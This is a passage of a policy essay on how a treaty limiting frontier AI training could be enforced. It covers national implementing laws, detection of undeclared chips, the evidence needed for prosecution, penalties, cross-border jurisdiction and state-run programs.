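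Such automatic rules matter most for powerful countries. Bangladesh, Ecuador, China and the EU were among the parties whose compliance problems came before the CITES committee in 2023. Bangladesh later faced a suspension of trade in birds, and Ecuador one for sharks and rays, but China and the EU do not appear on METI's November 2025 list of suspensions. Their problems may have been less serious, or they may have fixed them. But the eight countries then under suspension for missing laws were Comoros, Djibouti, Dominica, Liberia, Libya, Oman, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia. No one has tested this remedy on a country with an economy close to the size of China's or America's.

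### Public ratings and conditional benefits

Public ratings can put pressure on a government even when no trade rule applies. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, uses experts from other countries to review a country's money-laundering controls. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but it found their practical results much weaker.

Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "gray list", which makes banks and investors more cautious. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates, which now wants to host frontier training, was put on the list in 2022 and removed in early 2024 after it stepped up investigations and prosecutions. This is fairly good evidence that ratings can change enforcement as well as statutes, if investors care about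 the ratings.

The Financial Action Task Force's reviews and gray list have had less effect on the United States. In 2016 its reviewers gave the country the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the gray list. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, although Congress had not repealed the law. A president who opposed an AI treaty might likewise weaken a law on AI training without repealing it, for example by exempting favored developers or leaving the licensing office without staff.

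A legislature can make a failure to carry out a treaty harder to hide by requiring regular reports. Britain's chemical weapons law requires the minister to report to both houses of Parliament every year on how the act is working, and the report from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero covers declarations, inspections and licensing. An AI statute could require the number of applications, refusals, inspections and stop orders to be reported. If a country's training runs doubled and its inspections fell to zero, its legislators and its treaty partners would find out at the same time.

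A treaty can also make a benefit conditional on a country first doing what it promised. In 2009 the United States and the United Arab Emirates signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. The Emirates had to bring the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, into force before the United States would license exports of nuclear material and equipment under the 2009 agreement. They did so in December 2010.

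Advanced AI chips could serve the same purpose, as they would under Trager and colleagues' certification plan. Withholding chips until the laws are in place is better than taking them away later, because a government that already has 100,000 of them can keep training models during negotiations. But the seller has to hold to the condition. If the United States wanted a large data center deal badly enough, it might accept a promise of legislation instead of a law.

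### When only a few countries matter

The implementation figures count a small island the same as China, so they make the record look worse than it is for the purposes of an AI treaty. The United States, China, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and all 27 EU members have complete laws under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and CITES. Most of the countries without laws could not train a frontier model.

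The main AI powers might not all carry out a treaty, because a ban on frontier training would hit some of the most valuable companies in the world. Few companies lose much money because they can't make nerve gas. An AI treaty would also be close to useless if the United States or China had no statute implementing it, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention can function without one in Tuvalu.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it belongs to neither older treaty because most governments do not recognize it as a state. The IAEA has still inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under an agreement that includes the United States, and an AI treaty body could try a similar arrangement for chip factories.

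The number of countries whose compliance matters would also grow as algorithms improve. A month-long training run at Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1,000 H100 chips, which cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and the treaty lowered its limit to match, after three years a banned run would need only about 37 of these chips, costing a little over $1 million. Kenya could easily host that many, but it has reported no law under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its CITES law is incomplete after more than 45 years.

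A treaty could take effect only after each of the few countries that can already host the largest runs had a statute in force and a regulator with staff and powers, as confirmed by reviewers from the other parties. Each of these countries would therefore have a veto, as with the conditional ban discussed earlier, so the list should be very short. Other countries could join immediately and receive legal help, but would get no large shipments of chips until their laws passed the same review. Reviewers would have to return every year or two, since a competent regulator can later lose its staff, budget or political support.

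## Detecting, prosecuting and reaching unlicensed training

Even if all the countries that matter have passed complete laws and staffed their regulators, officials still have to find an unlicensed training run and prove who was responsible for it. They also have to get hold of people and chips that may be in another country, and the developer will sometimes be their own government.

### Finding undeclared chips

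Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They consider the first manageable because, in the worst case, inspectors can shut down a monitored building. The second is manageable for now because so few companies make the essential parts. For example, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

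As the computation needed for a dangerous model shrinks, the search for undeclared chips is the first enforcement measure to fail, because a small data center looks much like any other building. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. A government could locate more than 15%, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, while a regulator could order known owners to say where their chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips.

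Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-class chips, but the evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from a single program for classifying satellite images, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the program was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

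The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take at 40% of peak speed. The last column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| H100-class chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years | Unlikely |
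| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP, the level in Aguirre's essay, is therefore fairly easy to police today. A violator with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach that limit, and one with 100,000 would need a very conspicuous building. A ban at 10^24 FLOP, the level in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is much harder to police, because a site with 1,000 chips could reach that limit in a month. The lower limit is still useful, because law-abiding companies would respect it and violators would have to keep their runs small to avoid notice.

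The higher limit would soon become harder to police. A site with 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the limit started at 10^27 and fell threefold each year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would drop below that figure in just under two years. A violator could then break the ban within a year at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

Regulators can also visit sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks on the users of American exports, in 73 countries, during fiscal year 2025. At that pace, inspectors could visit every known data center above 10 megawatts within a year, but visiting all those above 0.1 megawatts would take five to sixteen years.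 Inspecting a data center properly would also take longer than most export checks.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Once investigators have found a run, a prosecutor has to show that it exceeded the limit and that the defendant controlled it and knew what was happening. The amount of computation is easy to prove if the company has kept honest logs, but may be difficult to prove otherwise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

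Cloud companies' billing records are the best evidence available now because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But they don't necessarily show how close the chips ran to peak speed. Suppose the bills prove that a developer used 5,000 chips for 60 days. The training run took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged 30% of peak speed, and 1.3 × 10^25 if they averaged 50%. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a jury could reasonably doubt that the developer exceeded it.

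A legislature could avoid this problem by also requiring a license for any run that uses more than 2.8 million H100-hours. A run that uses fewer could not reach 10^25 FLOP, even at full speed. The rule would cover some runs well below the FLOP limit, but a prosecutor could prove a violation from billing records alone.

Software can help investigators decide where to look. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which are training, and such a program is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six is correct. A flag is good enough to justify asking a customer for records, but not to convict anyone. The 95% figure also comes from tests with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically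 tested the programs on people trying to fool them.

Chips that securely counted their own operations would provide much better evidence. H100s already have counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started now, courts could expect such evidence between 2032 and 2034.

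Proving who controlled a training run can be harder than proving its size. One company may own the chips, a second rent them, and a third employ the engineers. The most useful evidence probably shows who could start and stop the run, who paid for it, and who received the weights. The statute should cover anyone who directs or funds an unlicensed run, and anyone who knowingly hosts one.

Prosecutors in recent chip-smuggling cases have relied heavily on private messages to prove knowledge. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes court records in which a man accused of conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China allegedly told his partner not to mention China and added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us." An engineer who wrote to colleagues about a missing license would be similarly easy to convict.

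A cloud provider is more likely to claim that it never asked what a customer was doing. American courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact it thought highly probable, so carelessness is not enough. If the law required providers to check large customers and penalized them for failing to do so, prosecutors could enforce that duty without proving willful blindness.

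### Do the penalties deter?

Chip smuggling is the closest comparable crime, since it involves the same hardware and some of the same companies. Enforcement before 2025 was poor. CNAS's 2025 working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to significantly undermine American controls. It added that China's long history of smuggling American technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Torres Trade Law quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, as saying that too many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business".

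Enforcement then became much tougher. The bureau's penalties, civil and criminal, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Prosecutors have also brought some very large cases:

- In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas businessman named Hsu pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million of chips. The Department of Justice put his maximum sentence at ten years. According to The Wire China, one of Hsu's orders was for 2,400 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months.
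- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. One of the others, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports.
- The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of a technology company's owner, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling servers to China through other countries. He has not been convicted.

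These cases show that the profits attract people despite long maximum sentences. They don't show whether the higher penalties work, because the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, before penalties rose, and more arrests may only mean that more agents are looking.

They also show how slow criminal law is. Sun pleaded guilty about three years after the alleged scheme began. In that time, the computation needed for a given AI capability could fall 27-fold. Gerut quotes a defense lawyer who says most such investigations take years to develop. Staffing is part of the reason. A former senior agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that most of the bureau's field offices had only 10 to 12 agents. The administration has since asked Congress for enough money to double the workforce devoted to export controls.

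Actual sentences tend to be far shorter than the maximum. Sun and his co-defendants faced up to 20 years. A man who conspired to send military-grade radios to Russia received 31 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice. In June 2026 another defendant received 18 months (Law360's *Wash. Resident Gets 18 Months For Russia Export Conspiracy*). Neither case involved AI chips, and judges may treat a dangerous training run more severely. But the 20-year penalty in the Sanders-Casar bill is not a reason to expect 20-year sentences.

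Fines are the weakest deterrent for a rich developer. In February 2026 the bureau fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegally exporting $126 million of goods. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Suppose an AI law capped fines at twice the cost of the computation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the maximum fine would be $280 million. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be $70 million, too little to deter it if it expected to earn $1 billion from the model. A fine based on the company's worldwide sales would deter it more.

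Prison is likely to deter AI engineers more than smugglers. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment matters more than its length, and an engineer who can earn a high salary legally has little reason to accept even a small risk of prison. Keep the Future Human proposes personal criminal liability in some cases for the most dangerous systems, so that a company's leaders are at risk.

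Export law already has something like an industry ban. In fiscal 2025 the bureau issued 29 orders denying export privileges to people and companies with certain convictions. A ban from the AI industry could work the same way if employers and cloud providers had to check a list before hiring someone or renting out chips. It would be a serious threat to a specialist, though less so to one willing to work in a country that ignored the list.

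Dissolving a company is so drastic that prosecutors may hesitate to ask for it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Dissolution would also leave the weights intact, so a court would have to order someone to secure them before creditors sold the company's assets.

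A commercial developer has another reason to comply, because a model is hard to sell openly if its developer can't admit to having trained it. Smugglers don't have this problem, and neither do governments, or companies that use a model only for their own research.

### A firm that moves to a country outside the treaty

Suppose Canada refuses Pinemoor a license and the company moves to a country that has not joined the treaty. A Canadian law based on territory would cover only what Pinemoor did before it left, such as planning the training run or sending its code abroad.

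A law based on nationality, like Britain's chemical weapons ban, would still cover Pinemoor's Canadian staff. It would not cover their foreign colleagues or, usually, a new company they set up abroad. Canada would also have trouble arresting anyone, because extradition treaties normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the new host country may have chosen not to make it one.

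Suspects can stay out of reach even when prosecutors have a strong case and a helpful ally. In 2024 Greece extradited a Bulgarian man whom American prosecutors accused of illegally exporting sensitive U.S. technology. A judge in Texas later sentenced him to the 38 months he had already spent in custody. The Department of Justice (2026) said his father and another defendant were still fugitives. Pinemoor's engineers might never be able to visit Canada or its allies again, which would deter some of them, but the model would still exist.

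Controlling the supply chain is more effective because it can stop a training run before it starts. Pinemoor needs chips, and parties to the treaty could refuse to sell them to its new host. The United States already applies its export rules to many chips made abroad with American technology. If Pinemoor took its old chips along, it could still lose technical support. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for illegally diverted systems.

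This kind of jurisdiction depends on a few governments. Canada could ask the United States to withhold chips, but the United States could refuse unless the treaty required it to comply. American policy also changes quickly. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, recounts that since the start of 2025 the US government has published two major rules, one on AI exports that it then informally rescinded and another on the affiliates of restricted companies that it then paused. A treaty should therefore oblige chip-producing countries to keep their controls in place when administrations change.

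Scher and colleagues would also use economic sanctions against countries that refuse to join. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country. A small country hosting one runaway company seems likely to join, but the coalition would have to be formed first.

### A developer that rents a foreign cloud

Now suppose Pinemoor stays in Canada and rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia, which its engineers control from Toronto. If the Canadian statute punishes only training "in Canada", Pinemoor's lawyers will argue that the training took place in Malaysia.

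Canada might be able to prosecute someone who directs an unlicensed training run from Canada on chips in another country. In *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), a man in Toronto had run a telephone sales office that defrauded Americans, who sent their money to Central America. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada could prosecute him because a significant part of the crime had happened in Canada. But a legislature should not make prosecutors depend on this argument. It could make it an offense to direct an unlicensed run from Canada, wherever the chips are.

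This case is easier than the first because the defendants are still at home, but evidence is difficult to get. Canada would have to ask Malaysia for the provider's logs, and formal requests between governments often take months. If the provider were American, the United States could get the records faster, since a 2018 law lets American authorities order American providers to produce data they control in other countries. A treaty could require every party to preserve logs on the day another party asks and hand them over within a week or two.

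If Malaysia has joined the treaty, its own law should require the provider to check for a license before renting out so many chips. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. An authority would still have to add up each customer's counts across providers.

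If Malaysia has not joined, chip exporters could require its data centers to check their customers as a condition of sale. Export controls on chips do not automatically require such checks. Ansari notes that existing American controls cannot by themselves prevent a restricted company from renting computing power that it is barred from buying.

A provider's ownership can also be unclear. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some companies based in the United States but owned by Chinese firms had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has said it will require licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged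 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Unless the exception also depends on ownership, it could cover some of the companies that worry the government most.

### A run spread over several countries

Suppose Pinemoor trains one model at sites in Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If all three countries require a license above 10^25 FLOP but count only the computation on their own territory, Pinemoor doesn't need a license in any of them.

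Each country's aggregation rule therefore has to count computation done abroad. All three could then prosecute Pinemoor, and the treaty would need to specify which country goes first. The best choice is probably the country from which Pinemoor directed the run, because the defendants and their messages are likely to be there.

Whichever country prosecutes would have to prove that two-thirds of the computation happened abroad. American courts accept foreign business records in criminal cases if someone at the company certifies them, so a French cloud provider's ordinary logs would be admissible. But an American prosecutor who wanted to use a report that a French inspector wrote for the trial would probably have to bring the inspector to court, because the Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that a defendant has the right to question the analyst behind a laboratory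 certificate.

The table compares the three ways of claiming jurisdiction.

| Basis | Firm moves to a non-party | Developer rents a foreign cloud | Run spread over several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Covers only acts before the move | Covers the developer, if the law forbids directing a run from home | Works if each country counts the whole model |
| Nationality | Covers citizens, but arrests are difficult | Adds little, because the developer is at home | Lets the developer's home country prosecute everything |
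| Supply chain | Can deny chips and support | Can make providers check customers | Can do the same at every site |

Territorial jurisdiction is enough for most cases between parties to the treaty. Jurisdiction based on nationality usefully adds to this, but it mainly affects people who want to return home. For countries outside the treaty, only controls on the chip supply chain have much chance of stopping a training run in time, and that chance will shrink as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

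### When the state is the developer

Licensing laws usually exempt the military. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power reactors but not naval ones. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Legislators tend to accept such exemptions because they don't want a civilian regulator to delay a weapon or learn about a secret program.

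A legislature could refuse to exempt government agencies. Britain's nuclear weapons factories, for example, have needed civilian nuclear site licenses since 1997. But the regulator only checks that the sites are safe and has no say in whether Britain builds warheads. An AI licensing office would have to refuse an intelligence agency permission to train a model the prime minister wanted.

Even if the office had a legal right to refuse, it would be in a weak position. Its staff might lack the security clearance to know that the run existed. A fine would only move money from one government account to another. The prosecutor works for the same government, and judges are often reluctant to question claims about national security. Legislators on an intelligence committee may know about the run, but they may approve of it, especially if they think a rival country is doing the same.

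The Soviet Union shows how little a treaty promise can mean when the government that made it runs the banned program. It ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 and went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Soviet law could not have stopped the program, because the government itself had ordered it. The treaty also had no inspectors who could investigate at Sverdlovsk.

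The draft treaties by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues deal with the problem by binding the state directly, including its military. Scher and colleagues assume that every party will want to satisfy itself that the others have no secret projects, so their draft relies on intelligence services as well as inspectors.

Detection is hardest when the government hosting the site does not want to enforce the law. A willing government can get electricity records and fly over any building in the country. A foreign government needs permission for both, and without it must rely on satellites, spies and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in three days to a month. At present, nobody could assure the United States or China that the other was not secretly training models with that much compute.

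Intelligence may raise a suspicion, but it can rarely prove that a program does not exist. Inspectors from outside the government being checked can at least confirm what is happening at the sites they visit. Rivals have accepted such visits before. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear bases.

Inspecting a data center, however, gives away more than counting missiles. An inspector can count warheads without learning how they work, but has to know something about what a chip is computing to tell training from other uses. Ansari argues that equipment for such checks need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterward, which is the standard for nuclear seals. At the most secret sites, a government might agree to keep the number of chips too small for a banned run, so that inspectors would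 only have to count them.

Tracking new chips from the factory would gradually make secret government projects harder, because a military could not expand or replace its hidden stock without buying chips that other countries were watching. If the tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before it began. Governments could start tracking years before agreeing on a ban, and each year they wait adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.
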